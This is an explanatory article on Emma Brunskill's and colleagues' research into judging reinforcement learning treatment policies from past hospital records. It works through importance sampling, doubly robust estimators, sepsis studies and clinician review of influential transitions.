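# Emma Brunskill on evaluating reinforcement learning policies in healthcare data

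## How a treatment policy is judged from past hospital records

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm searches for a policy that leads to good outcomes over the whole course of an illness. A policy is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every state a patient may be in. Programs that play video games learn by trial and error over millions of games, but no one can let a program experiment on patients that way. Hospitals have years of records showing what clinicians did and how their patients fared. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is the attempt to estimate from these records how patients would have fared under a different policy. The proposed policy is called the evaluation policy, and the policy that produced the data, here the clinicians' actual practice, is called the behaviour policy.

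Emma Brunskill is an associate professor of computer science at Stanford University and an associate director of its Causal Science Center, according to a conference talk notice (AISTATS, *Keynote*, 2026). In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Thomas and Brunskill introduced an estimator that medical studies still use. Brunskill also co-wrote *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018), with Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, on estimating clinicians' treatment probabilities in sepsis care, and *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020), on asking clinicians to check the records behind an estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues wrote two related papers without her. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018)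 tested Thomas and Brunskill's estimator on sepsis records and showed how such estimates can mislead, and *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) presented the main cautions to doctors in *Nature Medicine*. Omer Gottesman and Finale Doshi-Velez, both then at Harvard, co-wrote all four healthcare papers.

Brunskill uses an example from education to argue for evaluating a policy before use. In Stanford Engineering's *Emma Brunskill*, a podcast interview from January 2020, she described a game that teaches fractions. Her group used old data from around 10,000 students to choose a better order of activities, and estimated that students would persist 30% longer. A study with 2,000 new students then found a 30% improvement. What mattered to her was that the prediction came first: "I can tell you how much better it's gonna be." In her research statement, *Emma Brunskill*, she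 notes that many health settings may never allow such experiments, so people there have to rely more on predictions from old data.

### The sepsis problem

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by an infection. Treatments in intensive care include intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and doctors differ widely in how much they give and when. Gottesman and colleagues used data on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and divided each stay into 4-hour steps. The average stay lasted 13 steps, a little over two days.

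The state is a summary of the patient's recorded data at a given step. The data had 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. For their main tests, the researchers sorted these measurements into 750 clusters and used the cluster as the state at each step. The action is the treatment given over the next four hours. Each of the two treatments has five dose levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors gave, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. A trajectory is one patient's sequence of states, treatments and rewards, and its return is the total reward.

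The value of a policy is the average return expected if clinicians followed it. In this cohort 21% of patients died, so the average over the actual outcomes is 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100 = 58. The study also discounted rewards by 5% per step, as is common in reinforcement learning, which lowers the average to about 30 for a stay of 13 steps. The worked examples here omit discounting.

Survival is a coarse reward, but more convenient rewards can lead to harmful treatment. Gottesman and colleagues warn in the 2019 guidelines that an algorithm rewarded only for hitting blood pressure targets may overdose patients with vasopressors. A policy's estimated value is calculated from the reward, so any flaw in the reward also affects the estimate.

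### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling estimates the value of a policy by counting some past patients more heavily than others. Brunskill's lecture slides *Batch / Offline RL Policy Evaluation* (2022) give an example with one decision and four options, whose average rewards are 10, 1, 0 and 0.5. The old policy picked the first option 20% of the time and the second 50%, and the average reward in its data is about 2.6. A new policy would pick the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. Each result from the first option therefore counts four times (0.8 / 0.2), each result from the second counts 0.4 times, and the rest are not counted. The reweighted average is 8.2, which is exactly the new policy's expected reward.

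With a sequence of decisions the ratios multiply. For $N$ patients, where patient $n$ has return $R_n$,

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the evaluation policy gives treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the clinicians give it. The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how the patient responds to each treatment, but those response probabilities are the same whoever chose the treatment, so they cancel in the ratio. The method therefore needs no model of the disease, which is a major advantage.

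Suppose the evaluation policy always recommends one fixed treatment per state, and three patients each went through two decisions.

| Patient | Clinicians' probability of giving the recommended treatment | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, then 0.25; gave it both times | 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8 | +100 |
| B | 0.5, then 1; gave it both times | 1/0.5 × 1/1 = 2 | −100 |
| C | Gave something else at one step | 0 | +100 |

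Patient A counts eight times because clinicians would treat only one in eight such patients this way, so A also represents the other seven. The plain estimate is (8 × 100 − 2 × 100 + 0) / 3 = 200, which is impossible because the best possible outcome is +100. The formula is correct on average over many datasets, where the weights average 1, but in this small sample the three weights add up to 10 instead of 3.

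Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. That gives 600 / 10 = 60, equivalent to 80% survival, and the estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns. However, this method introduces some bias. With a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return, which reflects the clinicians' policy. Thomas and Brunskill explain that as patients accumulate, the estimate moves from the value of the clinicians' policy towards that of the evaluation policy. The estimate of 60 is plausible but based on very little data, because patient C has zero weight and A has four fifths of the total. Researchers track this problem with the effective sample size, which Gottesman and colleagues count as the number of patients with non-zero weight, two in this case.

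Long stays make this problem much worse. If clinicians match a fixed recommendation half the time, the chance that they match it over all 13 steps is 0.5 to the 13th power, or 1 in 8,192. If every stay were that long, only two or three of the 19,275 sepsis patients would count, each with a weight of 8,192. If clinicians match nine times in ten, about a quarter of the patients would count. We can therefore learn far more from records about a policy that adjusts current practice than about one that departs from it. The same problem occurs outside sepsis. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients, found an effective sample size of 0.21% and ruled out importance sampling.

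One standard refinement weights each reward only by the ratios for the decisions that came before it, since later treatments cannot change an earlier outcome. This helps with a disease like diabetes, where blood sugar gives feedback at every step. In the sepsis problem, the only reward comes at the end, so its weight is still the full product of ratios.

Hospital records don't include the probability that a clinician would choose each treatment, so researchers have to estimate it from the same records, as Raghu and colleagues stress. Brunskill's group knew the probabilities in the fractions game because software chose the activities at random. With hospital data, any error in the estimated probabilities enters the denominators of the patients' weights. If the true 0.25 for patient A were estimated as 0.125, A's weight would double to 16 and the weighted estimate would rise from 60 to about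 78.

### Models, and correcting them with weights

The other approach is to build a model of how patients respond to treatment. An analyst uses the records to estimate how likely each next state is after each treatment in each state, and what reward follows. The analyst then computes how simulated patients would do under the evaluation policy. A related method, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), estimates the policy's value without simulation, using repeated regression to work back from later rewards to earlier decisions. Neither method multiplies long chains of ratios, so their estimates vary much less, and every patient in the data contributes to them.

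If the model's state leaves out something that matters, or its regression has the wrong form, more data will make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. Analysts also cannot judge the size of this error from how well the model fits the old data, because the evaluation policy may send patients into states, and give them treatments, that were rare in those data.

Doubly robust estimators start from the model's forecast and use the weights to correct it. The idea is an old one in statistics. Nan Jiang and Lihong Li carried it over to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and Thomas and Brunskill extended their estimator the same year, mainly by dividing the weights by their sum, as in the step from 200 to 60 above. The result is the weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator:

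$$\hat V_{\text{WDR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat v(s_0^i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \gamma^t w_t^i \left[ r_t^i + \gamma \hat v(s_{t+1}^i) - \hat q(s_t^i, a_t^i) \right].$$

The first term is the average return the model predicts at admission, where $\hat v(s)$ is the predicted return from state $s$ under the evaluation policy. The bracket is the model's prediction error at step $t$, which is the observed reward plus the predicted return from the new state, minus $\hat q(s,a)$, the return the model had predicted for the previous state and treatment. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $w_t^i$ is patient $i$'s weight up to step $t$ divided by the total for all patients.

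In an example with the same three patients, the model forecasts returns of 80 for A, −40 for B and 50 for C, and these forecasts stay the same until the outcome arrives. The average forecast is 30. A survived and did 20 better than forecast, with a weight share of 0.8, which adds 16. B died and did 60 worse than forecast, with a weight share of 0.2, which subtracts 12. The WDR estimate is therefore 34, compared with 30 from the model alone and 60 from the weights alone. A's survival affects the estimate less than it does with the weights alone because the model had already forecast a high return for A.

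The original doubly robust estimator is so named because it gives good estimates if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policy is known. Neither is guaranteed in a hospital, where the model may be imperfect and the treatment probabilities may have to be estimated. If both are wrong, the estimator can be inaccurate.

Thomas and Brunskill tested WDR in small simulated problems where they could compute the true value. It had the lowest error of all the importance sampling estimators they tried, and none of the others stayed within a factor of ten of its error throughout. In a problem designed so that the model would converge to a wrong estimate, the model's error levelled off while WDR's kept shrinking. In another, designed so that the model would quickly become correct, using the model alone gave a lower error than WDR, because even a perfect model cannot predict chance events and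 large weights magnify their effect. This matters for medicine, where two patients in the same state, given the same dose, often have different outcomes.

Their answer was another estimator, MAGIC, which uses weights for the first few steps of a trajectory and the model's predictions for the rest. It computes several such estimates with different switching points and averages them in the proportions that minimise estimated squared bias plus variance. The bias is hard to estimate because that requires the policy's true value, which is unknown, so MAGIC uses each estimate's distance from a confidence interval around WDR instead. In the simulations, MAGIC usually matched or beat the better of the two methods it combines.

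Medical studies still tend to report several estimators together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses model simulation, FQE, weighted importance sampling and WDR. Agreement among the four gives some reassurance about bias and variance. It is much weaker evidence that the records are free of flaws, because all four estimators use the same records.

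### Two assumptions about the records

All of these methods require the recommended treatments to occur in the data. Formally, wherever the clinicians' probability of giving a treatment is zero, the evaluation policy's must be zero too. Brunskill's slides illustrate this overlap requirement with a policy that would give vasopressors and data from a policy that never did. In that case, importance sampling has no patients to reweight. A model is more dangerous here because it still produces an estimate, by extrapolating. Analysts can check for this problem by counting how often clinicians gave each treatment in each state, but with long stays and many states the counts soon become small.

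The second requirement is that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. In the fractions game, an algorithm made the choices, so Brunskill's group knew everything that went into them. But she worried in the Stanford Engineering interview that clinicians may act on subtle things that are never recorded. Her host, the physician Russ Altman, said he may prescribe a once-a-day drug to a patient with two jobs and children, because that patient could not keep up with four doses a day, and he would rarely write the reason down.

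In a made-up case, 200 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that 100 of them are gravely ill. They give those 100 a high dose, and 40 die. They give the other 100 a low dose, and 10 die. The policy being evaluated is "low dose for everyone". Each dose was given to half the patients, so overlap seems fine. The low-dose patients get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, so the policy's estimated mortality is 10%, a value of 80 against 50 for the doctors. But if 60 of the gravely ill patients would have died on the low dose, the policy's true mortality is 35% and its value is 30. Twenty more patients would die than under the doctors' treatment.

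More patients would not help, since the estimate would only get closer to 80. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test on the records can confirm that they include every such factor. People who know how clinicians make these decisions have to judge that. Later work, some of it Brunskill's, examines how much an estimate could change if an unrecorded factor had only a limited effect.

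## 2018: tests on sepsis records show how estimates mislead

When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the sepsis records, the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment to poor outcomes. The records contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so nothing in them lowers the algorithm's estimate for no treatment. The algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which here was the one with the least evidence.

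In another experiment, the algorithm controlled only whether to intubate patients (connect them to a breathing machine). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It could identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

A clinician would spot either error quickly. The researchers went on to examine whether the usual evaluation methods would catch errors like these.

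### Recommendations that change with the clustering

The policy depends heavily on how researchers summarise a patient's condition. In one test, Gottesman's group used k-means, which starts from random positions and sorts similar measurements into a chosen number of clusters. They made 100 clusters, treated each as a patient state, and learned a policy. They then repeated this four times on the same data with new random starts. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

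Exact agreement is a strict test when there are 25 options, since uniformly random picks would agree 4% of the time. Some disagreements may be between neighbouring doses that work about equally well. Even so, a patient's dose shouldn't depend on where a clustering algorithm happened to start, and a good estimate for one of these policies is little evidence about the others.

A summary can also omit information that the hospital recorded. For example, clusters of current measurements leave out how much vasopressor a patient has already received. If past doses affect both the doctor's next decision and the patient's survival, omitting them causes the same problem as an unrecorded factor. Gottesman and colleagues advise asking expert clinicians whether the summary lacks anything they would need for the decision.

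### An estimate that rests on 25 patients

For their main tests, the researchers split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and estimating its value on the other 20%. They tried four estimators based on importance sampling, as well as a model of how patients respond to treatment.

The two estimators that do not divide the weights by their sum gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The two that do gave more realistic values. But dividing by the sum does not add any information, and the weights show how little there was:

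| Patients counted | Number | Average stay in 4-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 3,855 | 13 |
| Those whose doctors always gave the most common treatment for their state | 167 | 6 |
| Those whose doctors always matched the learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |

If the 25 patients all counted equally, one more death among them would raise the estimated mortality by four percentage points. They are also unusual in that their treatment matched the policy to the end. Such patients mostly had short stays, because every extra step gives doctors another chance to depart from the policy.

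The middle row is more worrying because over 95% of the patients drop out of the estimate even when the policy always gives the clinicians' most common treatment, which is as close to current practice as a fixed rule can be. The researchers therefore suggest evaluating policies that give some probability to several treatments in each state. More patients then match, and doctors would choose among several recommendations, which may be desirable anyway.

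The model's estimates varied much less, but they were far too optimistic. With a 5% discount per step, a reward at the end of an average stay shrinks to $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$ of its size. If a share $m$ of patients die, the value of a policy is roughly

$$V \approx 0.95^{13} \times \left[100(1-m) - 100m\right].$$

For the clinicians' own policy this gives about 30, in line with the estimates. With no deaths it gives about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall to about seven steps, since $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$. (The paper's figure is under six steps, but six steps would give about 74.) Anyone who knows the mortality rate, the average stay and the discount can repeat this check on a published estimate.

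The researchers then compared the learned policy with the clinicians' own policy, one that picks treatments at random, and one that never gives fluids or vasopressors. With Thomas and Brunskill's WDR estimator, the learned policy seemed best, because only its estimates were both fairly consistent and mostly above the clinicians' value. However, WDR retains some of the model's optimistic bias. When the researchers used weighted importance sampling without a model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and the policy that never gives either treatment appeared to be the best.

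This happened because a patient counts towards "never treat" only if doctors gave neither treatment at any step, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are less ill. In principle, the weights correct for this by making a gravely ill patient who went untreated stand in for many others, but the records may contain no such patient. For example, doctors might leave untreated 80% of 500 mildly ill patients and 0.1% of 500 gravely ill ones. The records would then probably contain about 400 untreated patients from the first group, each with a weight of 1.25, and none from the second. The estimated mortality for "never treat" would be the mortality of the mildly ill alone. The weights would add up to about 500 instead of 1,000, a sign that half the patients are missing, but weighted importance sampling divides by that sum, so the estimate doesn't show the gap.

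### The U-curve

Some researchers judge policies more simply, by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), mortality was lowest when the difference was near zero and rose as the difference grew. The paper described this pattern as "indicating the validity of the learned policy". Six months later, much the same team published a similar plot in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), where they wrote of "potential validity" instead.

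Gottesman and colleagues found the same U shape for their own learned policy, with patients doing best when their doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. That pattern seems to favor the policy, but the random and no-treatment policies also produced U-curves. For vasopressors, the three policies' curves were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between the recommended dose and the actual dose is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference whether or not the drug helps.

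The other curves look similar because the four non-zero dose levels are quartiles. A few patients receive very large doses, so the typical doses in the lower three levels all sit close to zero on the plot's scale. Recommending any of them looks almost the same as recommending no dose, and a random policy picks no dose or one of these three levels four times out of five. Levels of equal width would avoid this, but nearly all the records would then fall into the lowest few, leaving very little data on the most severe patients. The researchers advise against such plots in general.

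Researchers still use the plot. In *Smart Imitator* (2025), Perera, Liu and colleagues treated a V shape with the lowest mortality at zero difference as a sign that a sepsis policy was effective, although they also split the patients by severity and reported effective sample sizes. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, includes the same kind of plot with a statistical adjustment and a comparison with a random policy, and acknowledges that the analysis cannot establish causation.

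### Recommendations to researchers

Gottesman and colleagues think researchers should keep working with hospital records. They consider it unethical to publish sloppy results, but also unethical to ignore data that could improve care. They recommend a more modest goal, a policy that stays close to current practice. An algorithm might identify which existing decisions worked best and help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments", though it won't discover a superb treatment that no one has tried. It could also suggest small changes worth studying further.

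Anyone using importance sampling should check the distribution of the weights and confirm that the effective sample size is large enough to support a conclusion. Clinicians should be involved throughout. They can judge whether the records capture the information that guides treatment, whether the reward reflects what matters to patients, and whether the policy's departures from practice make sense. Something is probably wrong if a recommendation changes with a clinically irrelevant measurement.

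Clinical review would certainly have caught the advice to leave the sickest patients untreated. It's less clear how much review helps when a policy looks plausible and doctors disagree about doses, as they do with sepsis. The study also doesn't set out a procedure for such reviews, a problem Brunskill, Gottesman and others took up in 2020.

### How errors in the clinicians' probabilities spread

Raghu and colleagues, including Brunskill, measured how much errors in estimating clinicians' treatment probabilities can distort importance sampling. They started with a toy problem in which they knew the true probabilities. A simulated agent moves around a map for 15 steps, earning a reward near one corner and a penalty near another. They estimated the agent's behaviour policy from its past moves and varied the accuracy of the estimate. A mean error of 0.06 in the probabilities could move the value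 estimate more than 50% away from the one calculated with the true probabilities.

Such a small error matters because the ratios multiply. If the true probability of an action is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.44, the weight is 14% too large after one step and almost seven times too large after 15 such steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels an error that is the same for every trajectory, but in practice the errors differ between trajectories.

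Importance sampling therefore needs calibration, meaning that the predicted probabilities match the true ones. A model can be good at guessing which treatment a doctor will choose and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it gives a probability of 0.95 to a treatment that doctors choose 60% of the time.

On the sepsis data, the researchers compared a neural network, two other standard models and a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar past patients and counts what their doctors did. They scored calibration by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The neural network scored 0.21 for the least severely ill patients and 0.43 for the most severely ill, while the nearest-neighbour model scored 0.13 and 0.20. The neural network was often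 overconfident and did worst on the sickest patients, for whom there are fewer records to learn from.

This comparison favours the nearest-neighbour model, though. Nobody knows the clinicians' true probabilities, so the researchers built a benchmark by taking the 150 most similar patient states in a separate test set and counting the treatments given. The benchmark is also a nearest-neighbour estimate, so it is unsurprising that a nearest-neighbour model comes closest to it. Both also rely on the assumption that doctors treat patients with similar measurements in similar ways.

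A separate test avoids this circularity. The researchers divided the patients into two groups, estimated the value of the first group's treatment policy using only the second group's records, and compared the estimate with the first group's actual average return. In one version, they split the patients at random, so the two policies were nearly the same. In the other, the first group was half of the patients who never received vasopressors, and the second was everyone else. The table gives the mean squared errors.

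| Estimator and split | Nearest-neighbour model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling, random split | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Weighted importance sampling, vasopressor split | 2.04 | 4.65 |
| Weighted doubly robust, random split | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Weighted doubly robust, vasopressor split | 3.90 | 3.90 |

With importance sampling, the nearest-neighbour model cut the error by 39% in the first test and 56% in the second. These reductions are better evidence for the model than the calibration scores. With the doubly robust estimator, the choice of model made almost no difference, because the forecasts of patients' returns dominated the result. Those forecasts alone had an error of 0.177 on the random split, much lower than the doubly robust estimator's, and 3.87 on the vasopressor split, where the doubly robust estimator did no better.

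One weakness of the vasopressor split is that patients who never received vasopressors were probably less ill than the others, so their average return partly reflects their better health. An estimator could correctly predict how the other patients would fare without vasopressors and still score badly.

These tests used a version of the importance sampling estimator that Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill published in 2017. It makes a separate estimate for each length of stay and averages them, weighted by how common each length is, so short stays cannot crowd out long ones as they did among the 25 patients above. The estimates for long stays may still rest on very few matching patients.

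### Two sepsis papers from 2026

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how well each patient's stay had gone, based on the discharge summary. They learned a reward from these scores and trained a policy on it, using 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. To evaluate the policy, they measured the average distance between each patient's treatment and the policy's recommendations over the stay, and related this distance to the outcome.

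This analysis resembles the U-curve but controls better for differences between patients. The regression adjusts for age, organ failure score, other illnesses, lactate, shock index and ventilation. These are all baseline values, so the adjustment doesn't account for patients who deteriorate later and therefore receive higher doses. The odds of death were about 60% higher for each additional standard deviation of distance from the policy. Policies trained on two conventional rewards gave nearly the same figure.

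Tan and colleagues also included a random policy as a control, as the 2018 critique would suggest. In MIMIC-IV, the distance between a patient's treatment and the random policy had no link with mortality, which is reassuring. But patients whose treatment was further from the random doses came out of shock about four hours sooner. In a second dataset of 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, where the score for other illnesses was unavailable, each standard deviation of distance from the random policy was associated with 27% higher odds of death. A random policy contains no medical knowledge, so something else must explain these links. One likely explanation is that very low and very high doses are, on average, furthest from a random pick, and the patients who receive them differ in how ill they are.

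The researchers call their results associations and do not claim that the policy is optimal. They avoided off-policy evaluation because each policy was trained on a different reward, which makes the values hard to compare. This reason does not seem decisive, since one could estimate every policy's value using the same reward, such as survival.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, designing a policy for off-policy evaluation from the start. Importance sampling needs a probability for each treatment, and free-text advice has no clear one. Their language model, trained to imitate clinicians, instead gives an exact probability to each of the 25 dose combinations. The system draws eight candidates from these probabilities, and a separate model trained on patient outcomes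 picks the best. A formula gives the probability of each final recommendation. If the treatment ranked highest by the second model has probability $p$ in each draw, the system recommends it with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, so a 20% chance per draw becomes an 83% chance overall.

On 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for this policy and 0.667 for the clinicians. The difference of 0.214 had a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave a higher estimate for the policy than for the clinicians, but the doubly robust estimator uses the same fitted predictions, so the two methods' estimates are not independent.

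The weights give much less reason for confidence. Pei and colleagues calculate the effective sample size as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weight shares, which also falls when a few patients dominate. Two patients with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 count as about 1.5 by this measure. For the new policy, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, a proportion nearly as small as in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. The researchers had limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios hit a limit. Even a simpler model that only imitated clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences from the estimated behaviour policy compound over a stay.

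Another reason to doubt the 2018 estimate of 0.881 is that it implies an implausibly large fall in sepsis deaths from adjusting two treatments. These patients had about 9.6 decisions each and the discount was 1% per step, so a policy under which everyone survived would have a value of roughly 0.92. By a rough conversion, a value of 0.881 means that about 2% of patients would die, compared with 15% in the data.

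The paper acknowledges these limits and states that exact probabilities do not make an estimate precise. In a second test, on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, the researchers blended each policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour to keep the effective sample size above a set minimum. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. These patients were sicker and the policy chose only among vasopressor doses, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the better overlap.

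## 2020: asking clinicians to check the records behind an estimate

A hospital dataset contains thousands of treatment decisions, more than a clinician can read. The 2018 study recommended involving clinicians in evaluation but did not specify which records they should look at. Omer Gottesman, Joseph Futoma, Yao Liu, Sonali Parbhoo, Leo Anthony Celi, Emma Brunskill and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a way to choose them in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, presented at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. An analyst computes how much each record affects the estimate and shows a clinician the few that affect it most.

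An error bound is the usual way to express doubt about an estimate. The researchers considered most such bounds either too wide to be useful or dependent on assumptions that hospital data violate. A clinician can judge whether a patient's recorded response to treatment is believable, which the bounds do not take into account.

### Measuring influence

The influence of a transition is the estimate without it minus the estimate with it. Dividing the size of this change by the size of the estimate gives a percentage:

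$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v, \qquad \tilde I_j = \frac{|I_j|}{|\hat v|}.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the policy and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate after removing transition $j$. In their experiments, the researchers flagged every transition with an influence above 5%. Statisticians have used the same idea since at least 1980 to find the data points that dominate a regression.

The main experiments use a nearest-neighbour form of FQE. To estimate how a patient in state $s$ would fare after treatment $a$, the method finds all past transitions in which a similar patient received the same treatment, and averages what followed:

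$$\hat q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \left[ r_j + \gamma\, \hat q\big(s'_j, \pi_e(s'_j)\big) \right].$$

The sum covers the $N$ neighbours, which are the transitions within a fixed distance of $s$ that involve treatment $a$. Each neighbour contributes its reward $r_j$ plus the discounted estimate for its next state $s'_j$, assuming that clinicians follow the evaluation policy from there. That estimate is also an average over neighbours, so the calculation links records from different patients into chains.

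Removing a transition can therefore change an estimate in two ways. The first is direct and applies when the transition is one of the $N$ neighbours being averaged. If the average is $\hat q$ and the transition contributes $y_j = r_j + \gamma \hat q(s'_j, \pi_e(s'_j))$, removing it shifts the average by $(\hat q - y_j)/(N-1)$.

For example, a patient state might have four neighbours and only one decision left. Three neighbours have a reward of −0.5 and one has −0.9, so the average is −0.6. Removing the −0.9 record raises the average to −0.5, a shift of 0.1 or 17%, so the method flags that record. If the same record sits among 39 neighbours at −0.5, the average is −0.51 and removing it shifts the estimate by 0.01, or 2%, which is below the threshold. In the group of four, the method also flags the ordinary records, because removing any one of them shifts the estimate by 5.6%, so a flag can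 simply mean that data are scarce.

Removing a record can also change the estimates at earlier steps. Suppose the estimate at admission averages five transitions, and one of them leads to the state with four neighbours. Removing the −0.9 record then changes the admission estimate by a fifth of 0.1, or 0.02, even though the record describes a different patient at a later stage of illness. The policy's estimated value averages these admission estimates, so a transition has a large influence when it has few neighbours, lies on a path the policy would follow, and leads to an unusual return.

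To compute influence, the researchers save a table from the original fit that records how much each transition's reward contributes to each estimate. They can then calculate how removing one transition changes one admission estimate with a short sum over the few records that lead to the removed transition. This avoids the obvious method of deleting each transition in turn and refitting the model, which would require 6,863 refits for the hospital data below. The whole analysis takes less computation than the original evaluation.

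The paper calls these formulas exact, and they are for importance sampling and for a linear version of FQE. The nearest-neighbour formula adds the two routes separately and misses any interaction between them. For example, suppose an estimate averages two records, A and B. B ends with a reward of −1. A has no immediate reward and leads to a state whose estimate averages B and a third record with a reward of 0. The original estimate therefore averages −0.5 and −1, giving −0.75. Removing B would raise it to 0, a change of 0.75, but the formula gives only 0.5, or 0.25 for each route. The gap shrinks quickly as the number of neighbours grows, and an analyst could get the true figure for each flagged record by refitting the model without it. Some records just below the threshold might still be missed.

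The percentage also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward in the example turns −0.6 into 0.4, and the same shift of 0.1 becomes 25% instead of 17%. A 5% threshold is therefore not comparable across studies, and it is strictest when the estimated value is near zero.

### Three verdicts

If no transition exceeds the threshold, the evaluation appears reliable, though the researchers say it could still fail in many other ways.

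If some transitions do exceed it, a clinician reviews each one and judges whether the treatment, given to a patient in that state, would be likely to lead to the recorded next state. If the clinician finds every flagged transition believable, analysts can have some confidence in the estimate. Otherwise they can reject the evaluation, recompute it without the suspect transitions, or restrict the result to patients whose estimates do not depend on them. Often a whole sequence of transitions has high influence because they all lead to the same unusual reward, so the clinician needs to see only one of them.

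The last verdict does not require a clinician. An influential transition may lead to a dead end, a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy recommends. The records then cannot support an evaluation, although the dead end shows what kind of data is missing. Checking for dead ends matters because nearest-neighbour FQE has nothing to average there and counts future reward as zero. In the hospital study below, rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible value and a dead end makes the policy look better than the evidence warrants.

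The researchers illustrated the verdicts with a simulator of tumour growth. The policy gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops until month 30. The simulated clinicians followed the same policy but chose at random 30% of the time. The researchers knew the policy's true value because they could run it in the simulator.

| Simulated data | Flagged transitions | Error of the estimate | Verdict |
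|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients, predictable responses | None | Under 1% | Appears reliable |
| Fewer patients, predictable responses | A sequence ending in a dead end | 38% | Cannot be evaluated |
| Slightly variable responses | Several, all typical of the treatment | 8% | An expert would accept the estimate |
| Highly variable responses | Extreme outliers | 23% | An expert would reject the estimate |

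The verdicts match the errors well, but they cover only four chosen examples, and the paper does not report how often such verdicts would be right over many simulated datasets. No clinician reviewed the simulated patients. For the last two verdicts, the researchers predicted what an expert would conclude while they had the policy's true expected course plotted beside the records, which a clinician working with hospital data would not have.

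The same analysis works for importance sampling, except that it removes whole patients instead of single transitions and cannot detect dead ends. With weighted importance sampling, removing patient $j$ changes the estimate by

$$I_j = \frac{w_j}{W - w_j}\left(\hat v - R_j\right),$$

where $w_j$ is the patient's weight, $W$ is the total weight and $R_j$ is the patient's return. In the earlier example with three patients, removing patient A, who had a weight of 8 out of 10, would move the estimate from 60 to −100. For a patient with two thirds of the total weight, like the one in Pei and colleagues' sepsis study, the fraction is 2, so removal moves the estimate by twice the gap between it and that patient's return.

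On one cancer dataset, the five most influential patients differed across three kinds of importance sampling. A clinician's check of the records behind one estimate therefore doesn't cover those behind another, which makes checking harder in studies that report several estimators together.

### Six transitions from intensive care

The researchers then applied the method to patients with acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. They selected 1,733 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and used 346 to derive a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The 16 possible treatments combined four levels of fluids with four levels of vasopressors. The reward rose with mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, from −1 at 40 mmHg to 0 at 65 mmHg, with an allowance for mildly low pressure in patients who were producing enough urine.

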